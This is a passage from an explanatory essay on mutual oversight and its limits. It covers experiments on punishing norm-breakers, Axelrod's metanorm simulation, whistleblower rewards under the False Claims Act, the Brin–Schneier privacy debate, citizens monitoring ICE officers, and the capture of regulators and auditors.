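Experiments only partly support this prediction. In a laboratory experiment in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), people were less willing to punish a rule-breaker in larger groups, as predicted. But in *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), where people played the game once in groups of 3 to about 100, willingness to volunteer did not change steadily with group size, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. The percentages in the table are therefore poor predictions of what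 a particular crowd will do. People are often more willing to volunteer than the equilibrium assumes, at least when volunteering costs them little money.

People are less willing to punish when doing so is riskier. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed how people in real-life settings treated strangers who broke a social norm. People did not punish worse violations more, either by confronting the violator or by withholding help, and they worried more about retaliation as the violation got worse. In the terms of Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, the benefit of someone acting (*b*) went up, but so did the volunteer's loss from acting (*c*). This makes it risky to rely on bystanders to stop the gravest misuse of a technology, because accusing someone willing to release a pathogen is frightening.

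Many people may not punish at all. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, 2,010 people in total, play six economic games in which they could pay to punish others. The most common strategy was never to punish.

### Who punishes the silent?

One answer is to punish people who ignore others' wrongdoing. For example, a supplier that ignored an obviously suspicious order could lose its own customers. But the same problem then arises again, because someone must take on the burden of punishing the supplier. Theorists call this the second-order problem.

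The political scientist Robert Axelrod explored this problem in 1986 with a computer simulation, which Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt and tested in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). Twenty simulated players repeatedly get a chance to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and everyone else loses 1. Every other player has some chance of seeing the cheating, and one who does may give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheat. Every few rounds, the program copies the strategies that have earned the most points and drops those that have earned the least. Players who leave the punishing to others keep their 2 points, so punishment dies out and cheating takes over.

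Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which a player who saw cheating and did not punish it risked the same 9-point penalty from anyone who noticed. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and cheating nearly disappeared every time.

With far more computing power than Axelrod had, Galan and Izquierdo ran his simulation a thousand times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm against cheating nearly always held, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

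A player who stays silent about cheating saves 2 points but risks punishment from the 18 other players who might notice the silence. In the simulation, each of them is as likely to notice the silence as to have seen the cheating. If that chance is *p* and they always punish, the silent player loses 9 × 18 × *p* points on average, or 162*p*, so staying silent is the better choice whenever *p* is below about 1.2%. Once the norm is working, players cheat only when hardly anyone can see, so *p* is tiny and silent watchers usually go unpunished. More watchers then stay silent, and cheating returns.

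Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. A player could in principle lose 3,078 points in one round for failing to punish others, in a game where cheating earns 3. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the points lost by imposing it to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They think these smaller values are closer to real life, where people may grumble at a latecomer but seldom at the colleagues who said nothing.

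In the oddest result, the norm held in almost every run when the gain from cheating rose from 3 points to 10. Players cheated a little more often, so others had more chances to see which watchers failed to punish, and the rest stayed in the habit of punishing.

Misuse of a very dangerous technology is rare, so its watchers may go years without seeing a real case, and nobody can tell whether they are still looking. Unwatched certificate logs have the same problem. An organiser could give watchers practice by planting harmless offences, such as test orders for dangerous DNA, and seeing who reports them. A central agency can do this to its own staff just as easily, and probably should.

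These are simulations of very simple players, and modellers disagree about them. *The evolution of metanorms*, a 2009 replication, broadly supported Axelrod. It also found that players who punish cheats need not be equally ready to punish those who stay silent, whereas Galan and Izquierdo thought this equal readiness essential.

### When the wrong people get punished

Besides punishing too little, people may punish those who behave well, as Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*.

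They ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Students played in anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. If all four put everything in, each earned 32, but a player always earned more by keeping a token than by contributing it. In one version, players could then see what the others had contributed and pay one token to take three away from any of them.

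In Boston and Melbourne, players punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. Players in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh spent about as much on punishing people who had contributed the same or more as on punishing those who had contributed less.

| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20 tokens) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
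| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The chance to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students cooperated less in cities where they punished generous players more, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

Revenge seems to be one reason people punish generous players. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished generous players more in the next, though the experimenters never told them who had punished them. They may have guessed it was the generous players, who had most reason to resent a free-rider. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including dislike of people who make others look bad and distrust of strangers.

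Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. A comparison of sixteen groups of students cannot show which causes which. But it suggests that mutual oversight may be a poor substitute for weak police and courts, because it may work worst where they are weak. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment and formal law are complements, and that the damage from antisocial punishment gives modern states a further reason to reserve punishment for themselves.

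*Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (2017) found that requiring several people to agree before anyone was punished did not increase cooperation, though such a rule seems like a natural safeguard. The experiment used "noisy public monitoring", which sometimes misled the group about who had cooperated.

### Paying people to report

The most direct remedy for the volunteer's dilemma is to pay people who volunteer. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf, in a qui tam suit, when somebody has cheated it of money. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, a successful whistleblower typically gets 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Normally only the first person to sue over a given fraud can collect, so a witness who waits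 for somebody else to act may get nothing.

Congress increased the rewards in 1986. The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* list 31 whistleblower suits in the 1987 fiscal year and 340 cases that began in other ways. In 2025 there were 1,297 whistleblower suits, a record, and 401 other cases. Since 1986, whistleblower suits have accounted for $61 billion of the $85.7 billion in settlements and judgments. These figures don't isolate the effect of the rewards, because federal spending also grew a great deal and there is no comparison case in which the rewards stayed the same. Even so, this many employees probably would not have come forward without a reward.

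The $6.8 billion headline figure for 2025 includes large judgments that are still under appeal, such as $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, according to the TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Whistleblowers' awards fell by 31% that year, to $330 million. The government pays awards only from money it has collected. At a 15% share, $330 million would correspond to about $2.2 billion collected, well short of the $5.3 billion the government credits to whistleblowers' suits.

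Rewards also attract people who have witnessed nothing. "Data miners" search public records for signs of fraud and sue based on what they find. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ launches focus initiative to triage data miners filing qui tam complaints* (2026), they have filed more than 45% of all whistleblower suits since 2024, and in April 2026 the Justice Department set up a scheme to sort their complaints. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) describes this as an attempt to separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones, though the department also praised the public for "amplifying" its resources. Making reporting less burdensome reduces silence in Diekmann's game, but someone must then read the reports, and here a central office does.

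The Act would be hard to apply to dangerous technologies. It pays whistleblowers from the money recovered from a fraud, but a laboratory that secretly prints a virus with its own funds has taken no government money to recover. Paying a share of the recovery also gives whistleblowers some reason to let a fraud grow before reporting it, and that delay would be disastrous with a pathogen. A fixed reward, like the million dollars that Szilard proposed for exposing secret bomb projects, avoids both problems, but somebody has to fund it.

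### Protecting people who report

Retaliation may matter more than money. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing a job worth $200,000 would add $20,000 to the average cost of reporting. A law that reliably restored the job or its value would remove most of that added cost.

Legal protection against retaliation is not always reliable. The False Claims Act lets employees sue over retaliation, and Brook Jackson did so after working for Ventavia, which ran trial sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim because she had not stated a valid one (Willett 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, 13 November). The court may well have been right, but an employee deciding whether to speak up has to allow for the years such a case takes and the chance of losing it.

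Anonymity is a simpler way to protect people who report, but it works badly in small groups. The students in Herrmann's experiment took revenge even though they did not know who had punished them. If only five people could have seen what happened in a laboratory, the owner can guess who reported it or punish all five. Whistleblower rules for AI companies have the same limit when only a small team knows about a problem. Anonymity also makes hoaxes easier, which worried Rotblat.

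### Appointing a watcher

People can escape the dilemma without rewards if everyone knows who should act. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran a second version of their game in which one member of each group could punish more cheaply than the rest. Without any discussion, the groups came to rely on that person. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors promote cooperation in humans* (2015) describes a related experiment in which one player in a group of four could steal half of what the other three had, and any of the three could pay to get everyone's money back. As the title indicates, this unspoken coordination helped to promote cooperation, along with the players' taste for punishing and the money at stake.

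Formally appointing someone to watch does the same thing more dependably. The Nepalese villagers did this by hiring forest guards, while the Ugandan patients had no appointed watcher. Small groups also help if their members can recognise what they see. If the burden of reporting is a tenth of the benefit, a group of four experts who each have an even chance of noticing a misuse will report it 94% of the time. A group of amateurs with a 2% chance each will never report it much more than 90% of the time, however large the group.

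But four appointed experts begin to look like an agency. A paid guard, an office that sorts complaints and a court that hears retaliation claims are also specialists that take over some of the crowd's work. Most remedies for free-riding therefore bring back some central control. How much depends on whether outsiders can still act when the specialists do nothing.

The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers some power to enforce the law themselves. If the Justice Department declines to join a suit, the whistleblower may continue it alone. According to the TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, such suits accounted for $2.29 billion of that year's total.

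Some judges think this gives private people too much power. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that whistleblowers act as government officers without being properly appointed. An appeals court reversed the ruling on 1 September 2026, reasoning that a whistleblower holds no continuing position. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* notes that other constitutional objections remain open and that at least three Supreme Court justices have voiced concern.

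The government can also seek to end a whistleblower's suit. Besides the retaliation claim, Jackson had sued over the scientific integrity of the vaccine trials. The government first declined to join, then stepped in and asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be a heavy burden to litigate. The appeals court agreed that the government could do this. The Act "deputizes private citizens", Willett wrote, but the government still controls the claims.

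## Who loses privacy when everyone can watch?

Rewards and legal protection encourage people to report what they see, and every report reveals something about the person it concerns. A police officer who secretly looks up a former wife's car deserves that exposure, but a neighbour who receives a lot of parcels probably doesn't.

Brin defends this loss of privacy on the grounds that it falls on everyone, including the powerful. In 2008 he and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in print about whether a loss that everyone shares is fair.

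### Schneier's police officer

Schneier's *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) criticizes what he calls the mutual disclosure argument, which holds that the government will watch citizens but citizens will also watch the government, and that people who know each other's secrets can't use them as weapons. Schneier objects that this ignores differences in power. An officer who stops someone and sees their identity card can search police databases, open a record on them or put them on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives that person no comparable power. For the same reason, it would make no sense for a patient told to undress to ask the doctor to undress first.

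Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the idea. Suppose a resident has an exponent of 1, a police force has an exponent of 3, and each starts with 2 units of information about the other. That information is worth 2¹ = 2 to the resident and 2³ = 8 to the police. The table shows how these values change when either side doubles its information.

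| Who learns more | Worth to the resident | Worth to the police | Police advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 8 | 4 times |
| Only the police, in secret | 2 | 64 | 32 times |
| Both | 4 | 64 | 16 times |
| Both, and residents pool their influence until their exponent is 3 | 64 | 64 | None |
| Only the resident | 4 | 8 | 2 times |

When both sides learn more, the police advantage grows from fourfold to 16-fold, which is Schneier's complaint. But when only the police learn more, it grows to 32-fold. A society that can't stop its police from watching is therefore better off watching them back, which is Brin's case. They disagree partly because Schneier compares openness with neither side learning more, while Brin compares it with only the police learning more.

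Police can look up a driver's movements in data from plate-reading cameras, but a driver can't look up an officer's. Hymer (2026), in *US Police Are Using AI Surveillance Cameras to Stalk Partners and Exes*, cites a count by the Institute for Justice, a non-profit, of at least 18 recent cases in which officers allegedly used this data to track partners, former partners or strangers they had taken an interest in.

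### Brin's answer

Brin replies that unequal power is the problem that open societies developed to solve, and that secrecy makes it worse. He says people can raise their common "Schneier exponent" by joining campaigning organisations or organising themselves online. He also points to the courts, writing that almost every month an officer arrested somebody for recording the police, and each time a judge threw out the arrest.

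Pooling helps, but unevenly. A campaigning organisation can win a court order that protects thousands of people, but it isn't there when an officer stops one driver at night, and someone whose arrest a judge throws out has still spent time in a cell.

Schneier ends with a case that Brin thinks supports transparency. In 2005 New York police arrested a 17-year-old over a shooting that a surveillance camera had recorded. The teenager secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned the teenager. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the teenager seven years instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury.

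Schneier's position is consistent because he wants openness for officials but not for ordinary people. Brin objects that somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and that the powerful will write the definition and exploit its exceptions. He asks for one historical example of elites who let others stop them from watching.

The rule that police need a warrant to search a house is a partial example. It keeps them from seeing inside most houses, but the NSA's cancellation of ThinThread shows how easily an agency can drop such a limit when it controls the safeguard. Laws also often identify the powerful by office. Public-records laws, for instance, apply to a police department but not to its neighbors. Brin's question is harder to answer in borderline cases, such as when an officer goes home.

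Schneier is right that equal disclosure doesn't produce equal power, and Brin implicitly concedes this in the remedies he proposes. But Schneier goes too far in saying that mutual disclosure "fails utterly" between unequals. A police officer's name is of little use to someone during a stop, but it's essential for making a complaint the next day.

### Neighbours who informed

Schneier and Brin argued mainly about citizens and governments, but neighbours can harm one another too, especially when a government recruits them. In the 1980s about 1% of East Germans were unofficial informers for the Ministry for State Security (the Stasi). They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. If informers were spread evenly, someone with 100 acquaintances would have had about a 63% chance of knowing at least one.

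Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated how Stasi surveillance affected people after the regime had gone. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, so simply comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading. The researchers instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Each Stasi district office ran its own territory, so the number of informers per head changed abruptly at these borders. Nearly all other policy came from the central government, and officials had drawn the borders hastily in 1952, so the neighbouring counties should have differed mainly in how closely the Stasi watched them. To exclude purely local reasons for recruitment, the researchers also predicted each county's informers per head from the average in the rest of its district.

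In a 2019 draft of the paper, Lichter and colleagues compared counties one standard deviation apart in informers per head, a gap equal to more than a third of the average. In the more heavily watched counties, trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower, and people were less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. They earned €84 less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. Trust fell before incomes did, which fits the idea that distrust caused some of the economic damage. The effects were modest but outlasted East Germany. Because the study compares more and less heavily watched places, it doesn't show what life would have been like without the Stasi.

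The study is evidence most directly against a central regime that recruits its citizens as informers. East Germans could not watch the Stasi in return, and Brin could fairly compare the informers to his eavesdroppers behind paper screens. But Lichter and colleagues measured trust because it belongs to "civic capital", the shared beliefs that help a group overcome free-riding. Mutual oversight relies on unpaid work for the common good, so a scheme that asks neighbours to report one another in secret could weaken people's motive to do that work.

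The farmers Ostrom studied watched one another closely without this result, but they did it openly, at the canal gate. They were also watching for narrow offences, so a farmer learned when a neighbour closed the gate but nothing about the neighbour's politics. Rotblat's plan for citizens to report secret weapons work falls somewhere between this kind of monitoring and the Stasi's. The offence is narrow and the report goes to an outside body, but the reporter may be a trusted colleague.

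### Crowds that name the wrong person

A crowd can also harm people when no government has recruited it. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, citizens and companies gave the police thousands of tips, recordings and images, and the police quickly identified the two suspects. But *The Public as Partner?* (Marx, 2013) describes how "cybervigilantes" also published the identities of people who turned out not to be suspects.

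Publishing the wrong guesses did more harm than sending them to the police. Suppose 10,000 people appear in pictures of a crime scene, two of them are guilty, and one innocent person in a thousand looks suspicious. That gives about ten innocent suspects. A detective could check ten names in a few days without telling anyone. If a website publishes the names, ten people may lose their jobs or receive death threats before anybody checks.

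Requiring several watchers to agree gives little protection online, where a name that a thousand people have posted may come from one person's mistake.

Central authorities also make mistakes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to mistaken face recognition by March 2026. One man spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. Police held a woman for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. Nine is a minimum, since some wrongly arrested people never learn that software picked them out.

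The police mistakes were worse for each person because the police can lock people up, but they were easier to correct because a prosecutor can drop a charge and a court can order compensation. No authority can withdraw an accusation that strangers have copied thousands of times. On this evidence, the crowd should watch but leave judgments to someone who is accountable for mistakes.

### What happens to the video afterwards

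Sending evidence to the police instead of publishing it can add to official surveillance. In IEEE Spectrum's *We Are Crowdsourcing the Panopticon* (2026), Waydell Carvalho accepts that citizens' videos can contradict official accounts and have consequences for officials, but he argues that authorities routinely feed the same videos into their surveillance databases.

A video of an officer hitting a protester, with 40 bystanders in the background, is evidence against the officer, but it also records who came to the protest. If a police force compared the bystanders' faces with a database of a million people, using software that wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, it would get about ten false matches for each bystander, or about 400 in total. Most would be easy to dismiss, but the wrongful arrests show that officers don't always check.

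Footage that began as sousveillance can end as ordinary surveillance, and the person who filmed it has no say. The police would have cameras under a central regime too, but citizens film angles and places that police cameras miss, at no cost to the police. Carvalho also mentions civil liberties groups' warnings that smart glasses with face recognition could identify people as the wearer looks at them. An officer and a protester could both wear them, but only the officer could connect a name to a police record.

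In 2016, without telling residents, Baltimore's police flew a "spy plane" with cameras that could track everyone in public view across the whole city. The trial ended in scandal. *Big Brother's Bigger Brother* (Snyder, 2020) describes how organisers from poor minority neighbourhoods got the programme restarted in 2020, partly by presenting it as sousveillance, a way for citizens to track police officers. Residents who hoped to use it to track the police had to accept that the cameras would track them too.

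People who film the police can protect bystanders by blurring their faces and keeping the original for a court. Publishing a hash of the original at the time would let them prove later that nobody had altered it. Tripwire monitoring could not protect bystanders in this way, because it relies on keeping recordings encrypted, and anyone can copy a video posted on a public website.

### Filming immigration officers

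A dispute in the United States raises Brin's question about who counts as powerful. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds, arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. During the Trump administration's crackdown on illegal immigration, opponents have filmed ICE officers, published their locations and followed their cars.

Joshua Aaron's app ICEBlock let people mark on a map where they had just seen officers. According to Thubron, in *Apple pulled the ICEBlock app, now its creator is suing the government*, the app had more than 1.1 million users. Aaron argues that citizens have a duty to hold their government to account when they think it is doing wrong. Mark Hodges created another app, Eyes Up, to preserve videos of ICE operations. Hodges told WRTV, in *Creators sue Trump Administration officials for unlawful removal of ICE monitoring platforms*, that he had seen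 social media clips of officers treating people aggressively and knew such clips could disappear.

The government opposes the apps mainly on grounds of officer safety. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said ICEBlock put agents at risk "just for doing their jobs". Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, said assaults on ICE officers had risen by 500%. In September 2025 a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas, killing two immigrants, and the FBI said he had searched for tracking apps, including ICEBlock. An office has a fixed address, so a map of sightings probably did little to help him, but such a map could help someone ambush officers in the street.

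Apple removed both apps in October 2025 after the Justice Department demanded that it take down ICEBlock, and Facebook closed a Chicago group that shared sightings. Hodges and the group's founder sued. According to Indiana Public Media's *Federal judge grants injunction for ICE tracker sites* (2026), the judge found in April that officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals and had hinted that the companies might face prosecution. In November, Singh reported in Reuters's *Free speech nonprofit says US to end efforts to curb Facebook group* that the government had agreed to a permanent order barring such pressure.

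The order came 13 months after the removals. According to La Nación's *Revés para Trump*, it doesn't require Apple or Facebook to restore anything and covers no other app, so ICEBlock's separate case continues. This partly supports Brin, because citizens took the government to court and won. It also supports Schneier, because a few officials needed only days to carry out the removals, which the citizens then spent more than a year fighting.

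Other people have followed officials home. In August 2025 three women followed an unmarked government car from a detention centre in Los Angeles, livestreaming the journey. They said they expected it to lead to a raid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two women convicted of stalking ICE agent during Los Angeles immigration protests* (2026), but it went to an officer's home, where his wife and two young children were waiting. The women shouted to the neighbours that he worked for ICE, and one threatened to throw coffee in his face. Prosecutors said the family had to move to another county because of onlookers, according to CBS News' *2 women convicted of stalking ICE agent in Southern California*.

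The jury convicted two of the women of stalking but acquitted all three of conspiring to publish the officer's personal information. In June 2026, lawyers for the convicted women asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected what they did (Law360, *Constitution Shields Livestreamed ICE Agent Chase, Attys Say*). In a separate case, a judge sentenced a man to two years and three months in prison for harassing an ICE lawyer online and publishing the lawyer's personal details (MyNewsLA, *Judge Sentences Santa Monica Man to Prison for Doxxing ICE Lawyer*, 2026).

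| What people published | What it lets citizens check | Main risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of past operations (Eyes Up) | How officers treated people | Exposes the people under arrest as well as the officers | Government may not press Apple to suppress the app |
| Current sightings (ICEBlock, the Chicago group) | Operations as they happen | Helps people avoid arrest or attack officers | Order protects the group, while ICEBlock's case continues |
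| An officer's home | Almost nothing | Endangers a family | Jury convicted two women of stalking |

The case for protection is strongest for videos of past operations, which let the public judge official conduct without revealing where an officer is now. Reports of current sightings are harder to judge. Observers need them to arrive in time, but so would an attacker, and the government has a legitimate interest in carrying out lawful arrests. Delaying the reports by an hour or two would remove much of the danger, but also most of the chance to witness an arrest.

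Observers say that the government is also watching them. *Lawsuit Challenges Trump's Illegal Spying and Retaliation Targeting ICE Monitors* (Common Dreams) describes a suit accusing the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, of secretly recording the names, photographs, number plates and social media accounts of people who lawfully observe its officers. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country*, reports on a similar suit by the campaigning group Common Cause. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, each side holds recordings of the other, but only the government can search a face against official databases and send someone to that person's home.

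### The norm against nosiness

Brin relies mainly on a social rule to protect private life. In his restaurant example, diners disapprove of eavesdropping more than of anything the eavesdropper might hear, so people mostly mind their own business even though they could listen.

The rule against eavesdropping works in restaurants because the eavesdropper is visible and has to face the victim, but someone who watches a recording at home is unseen and does not have to face the victim. A recording can also reach many more people. If one person in 10,000 would ignore the rule, a restaurant with 50 diners has about a 0.5% chance of containing such a person, while a video with a million viewers would reach about 100 of them. Catching them would require a log of who watched what, which would reveal a lot about everyone's interests.

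The rule also does not restrain people who believe they have a duty to look. Another Practical Ethics post, *Panopticon Problems*, suggests that the big problem with a society where everyone can watch everyone might be purists rather than lost privacy. A purist who disapproves of how a neighbour lives will feel no shame about watching.

Mutual oversight also needs people to be nosy. A neighbour who asks why a small laboratory is receiving so many chemicals is breaking the norm against prying that Brin relies on. A stronger norm would give the laboratory's staff more peace at home, but fewer people would ask. Brin could answer that people can learn to be curious about dangerous work without prying into private life. They already do this up to a point, but a laboratory in a spare bedroom is both dangerous work and part of someone's private life.

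Vitalik Buterin doubts that people can count on such tolerance. In an April 2025 essay on his blog, summarised in Crypto News Australia's *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can't Be Trusted*, he argues that the idea of a fair society without privacy rested on two "overly-optimistic assumptions". One was that the world's most powerful leaders would be generally sane and well-intentioned. The other was that culture would keep improving, so people would not have to fear harsh judgement from their peers.

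A central regime depends on good leaders even more than a transparent society does, because nobody outside it can expose bad ones. It depends less on tolerant neighbours, because they can't see recordings that an agency keeps to itself. Someone with an unpopular religion in a small town might therefore prefer a distant agency, until the government turned against that religion too. Under either system, recordings may outlast the leaders and attitudes of the time, so something that seems harmless when recorded may get a person fired twenty years later.

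### Rules that open the office but not the home

Schneier would instead make officials visible and leave private people alone. He would put cameras on the police, in the offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and wherever else officials exercise power over people. He would also record every interrogation and give defendants a right to the recording.

Brin's question about who counts as powerful is easier to answer if the rule applies to what someone is doing instead of who they are. People could record an ICE officer during an arrest but not at home with his children. The rule wouldn't settle every case, since the unmarked car in Los Angeles might have been going to a raid, but it would have required the women to stop once they saw the family.

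Schneier's rule on interrogations also gives the recording to the person it affects, who has the strongest reason to check it, without making it public. Police could similarly tell drivers about searches of their licence plates after an investigation ends. In some cases the notice would have to be delayed, and somebody outside the police would have to limit the delay, because a force that set its own limit could put off the notice indefinitely.

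The greater difficulty is that most of the people Bostrom worries about are not officials. A private laboratory with a DNA synthesiser could do more damage than most police officers, but a rule that opens only government to scrutiny would not cover it. A state could extend the rule to anyone who uses a licensed technology, so that inspectors or rival laboratories could read the laboratory's synthesiser log while its staff's homes and messages stayed private. Pilots and surgeons already accept more scrutiny at work than other people do.

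A rule that reduced privacy only for officeholders and licence holders would not cover someone who prints a virus in a spare bedroom, since that person holds no office and would never apply for a licence. They would keep the same privacy as everyone else, so their neighbours could only notice something from outside.

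## How are the watchers captured?

A rule that lets inspectors read a laboratory's synthesiser log helps only if the inspectors report what they find. The laboratory's staff care a lot about what the inspectors write, and will probably meet them again next year. Even without taking a bribe, a monitor can come to serve the party it should check, because most people would rather not quarrel with someone they see regularly.

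*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments police business, explains why capture is hard to prevent. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found that they cooperated more with companies, and prosecuted less, when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back each time, and recruited from the industry. Cooperation can be useful, because an inspector who knows a factory can overlook a harmless breach in return for a real improvement. But years of contact also let each side find out whether it can trust the other with a corrupt bargain. People looking for police corruption therefore start with squads that deal with the same gambling dens and brothels for years, rather than with detectives who chase burglars. Rotating inspectors, the usual remedy, breaks up the useful relationships along with the corrupt ones.

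### A game between a firm and its regulator

Ayres and Braithwaite start from an example by the political scientist John Scholz. A firm can make a real effort to reduce its sulphur pollution, or it can evade the rules. The agency can be flexible about details or enforce every rule strictly. The table gives the sulphur removed each year and what the firm spends.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
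|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Regardless of what the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict. If both act on these incentives, they remove 75 tons for $3 million, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million. Repeated dealings can prevent this, because the agency can choose to stay flexible only while the firm complies. Under that policy, a firm that evades saves $1 million once but pays an extra $1 million in every year of strict enforcement that follows.

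Capture undermines this arrangement because, in Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a captured agency counts some of the firm's costs as its own. Suppose officials value the removal of 25 tons of sulphur at $1 million. Getting strict with an evading firm then gains $1 million worth of clean air but costs the firm $2 million. Officials who count each dollar of the firm's costs as more than 50 cents of their own will leave the firm alone. Once the firm realises this, it evades every year. Compared with honest cooperation, the firm saves $1 million, while 50 fewer tons are removed, a loss to the public of $2 million.

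Some sympathy for the firm is useful, though, because the same calculation discourages officials from harassing a firm that complies in earnest but breaks a technical rule. With these figures, the amount of sympathy needed to protect the honest firm is exactly enough to protect a cheating one too. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore look beyond payoffs to the inspectors' professional culture, and hope that colleagues will disapprove of both pettiness and selling out.

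### Adding a third player

Their main remedy is "tripartism", first set out in a 1991 article, *Tripartism*. The state gives a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. The group might be an environmental organisation, a trade union or an association of the firm's customers. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction on workplace safety. Elected union representatives could accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting, receive the report, and start enforcement themselves if they thought the inspector had been too lenient.

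Any one group can now enforce the law, so a firm that wants to evade it has to win over the agency and every group. Suppose it costs the firm $600,000 a year to win over each of them. A firm that would otherwise comply saves $1 million a year by evading safely, while a firm already fighting a strict agency saves $2 million.

| Whom the firm must win over | Yearly cost | Net gain, firm that would otherwise comply | Net gain, firm facing strict enforcement |
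|---|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Agency and one group | $1.2 million | −$0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Agency and two groups | $1.8 million | −$0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Agency and three groups | $2.4 million | −$1.4 million | −$0.4 million |

In this example, one group is enough to keep the complying firm honest, but the other firm needs three. The calculation also assumes that anyone can be bribed for enough money. Ayres and Braithwaite think some campaigners cannot be, and ask what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate.

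A group's leaders may still sell out, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the leaders' position to be "contestable". Members who can see what their leaders agreed to can replace them, and a rival group can compete for the seat. This does not require a very attentive public. Braithwaite once headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which put representatives on many government committees. Few consumers read those representatives' reports, but staff, executive members and former representatives read them often enough to occasionally force a representative out.

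Tripartism is most vulnerable to capture when the watchdog group is chosen. In its simplest version, the state or a council of groups picks the group that gets the seat, and a captured government would be tempted to pick a compliant one. Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to refuse groups that are not democratically run, but this safeguard also depends on the state's good faith. The danger is smaller if several groups have the right to sue, because the government then has to find several compliant ones.

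Other critics worry that the groups will be too aggressive. Scholz studied workplace safety in 34 American states and found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved, as measured by their complaints to the regulator, but poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that groups shut out of negotiations seek harsh, symbolic victories because they can get nothing else, and that real power would make them more practical. That is plausible, but they describe their whole case for tripartism as purely theoretical.

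### Auditors who worked for the polluters

The best experimental evidence on captured monitors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where private firms checked factories for pollution. From 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had to file a yearly audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke. Under the rules, the state could strike off an auditor who filed false reports and close a factory that filed none.

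Everyone involved told the researchers that the system didn't work. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to act on, and the factories went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old rules and made four changes for the rest, chosen at random:

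1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor by lot.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
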